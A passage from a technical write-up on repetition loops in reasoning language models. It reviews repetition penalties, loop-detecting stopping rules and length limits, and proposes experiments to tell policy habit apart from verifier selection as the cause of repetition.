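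Penalizing repetition during training can also reduce accuracy. *HAPO* (2025), which trains models to reason concisely, added a penalty equal to the share of tokens in repeated three-token sequences. Responses became shorter, but accuracy fell by about 5% on GSM8K, 8% on MATH500 and 9% on AIME 2024. Three-token sequences are so short that the penalty can apply even when a solution repeats "4 × 12" only to refer to an earlier product. The paper suggests that a smaller penalty on longer sequences might work better.

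### Stopping rules and length limits

A program can instead intervene once the model starts repeating itself. Xie, Zhong and colleagues trained a small classifier that reads the model's internal state at every double line break and predicts whether the preceding block is repetitive. After two flagged blocks in a row, the program cuts the text, adds a prompt to finish the solution and lets the model generate a fixed number of further tokens.

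Cutting responses off without the prompt to finish lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.8% to 83.2% at temperature 0.6, so some of the interrupted responses would have reached the right answer. Adding the prompt raised accuracy to 89.6%. At temperature 0, the full method shortened responses from three models by 25% to 57% and changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +1.2 points. Some responses began looping again after the cut.

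Duan and colleagues tried to predict loops before any wording recurred. Across eight models, their detector caught 64% to 76% of sentence loops, on average about 40 sentences early. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of responses that never looped, which is too many for a system that stops at every alarm. Reconsidering an approach is often useful but can look much like the start of a loop.

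A length limit is the simplest stopping rule, and it caps the computation spent on any kind of loop. But it can't supply an answer that the model never reached, and a limit low enough to save much computation would also cut off long, sound solutions. Stopping at the first complete final answer is enough to prevent remarks after it, and has little downside unless the model would have gone on to correct itself.

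### An experiment to separate the explanations

To measure how much of the repetition in search comes from the verifier, researchers could run the same policy on the same problems under three conditions. They would keep the prompts, temperature, length limit and division into steps the same, and turn token penalties off.

- With the verifier off, the policy writes each solution without any selection.
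- With random selection, the search draws the usual number of candidates but keeps survivors and picks the final solution by lot.
- With the verifier on, the search keeps the candidates with the highest scores.

Choosing at random among independent samples from a policy gives the same distribution as drawing one sample. Random selection should therefore produce as much repetition as no selection. Any difference would suggest that the search program itself affects repetition, for instance through the way it stops and restarts the policy at line breaks.

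| Result | Most likely cause of the repetition |
| --- | --- |
| Equal in all three conditions | The policy's own habit |
| Higher only with the verifier on | Selection by the verifier |
| Higher with random selection and with the verifier | The search program |
| Lower with the verifier on | The policy's habit, which the verifier partly suppresses |

A repeated line makes further repeats more likely, so the totals don't measure how strongly the verifier favours repetition in any one round. The researchers should also record the share of filler among each round's candidates and survivors. If 10% of the candidates in a round are filler and 30% of the survivors are, the verifier favours filler. If both shares are 60% late in a solution, the policy is sustaining the loop by itself, even if the verifier's earlier selections allowed it to start.

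Counts of repetition should separate repeated headings, duplicate lines, closing remarks and self-corrections, and should distinguish filler before the answer from filler after it. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in the share of solutions with repetition, each condition needs about 700 independent solutions. Several solutions to the same problem aren't independent, so the test should cover many problems.

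For training, the comparison needs four separate policies: one untrained, one trained on verifiable rewards alone, one trained with the verifier's scores added, and one trained with those scores shuffled at random among the responses to each problem. Researchers would then sample from all four without a verifier. Xie, Zhao and colleagues already have all but the one trained on shuffled scores. Running their looping test on the DAPO model would show how much of the rise from 0.9 to 25.4 self-correction phrases came with reinforcement learning on correct answers alone.
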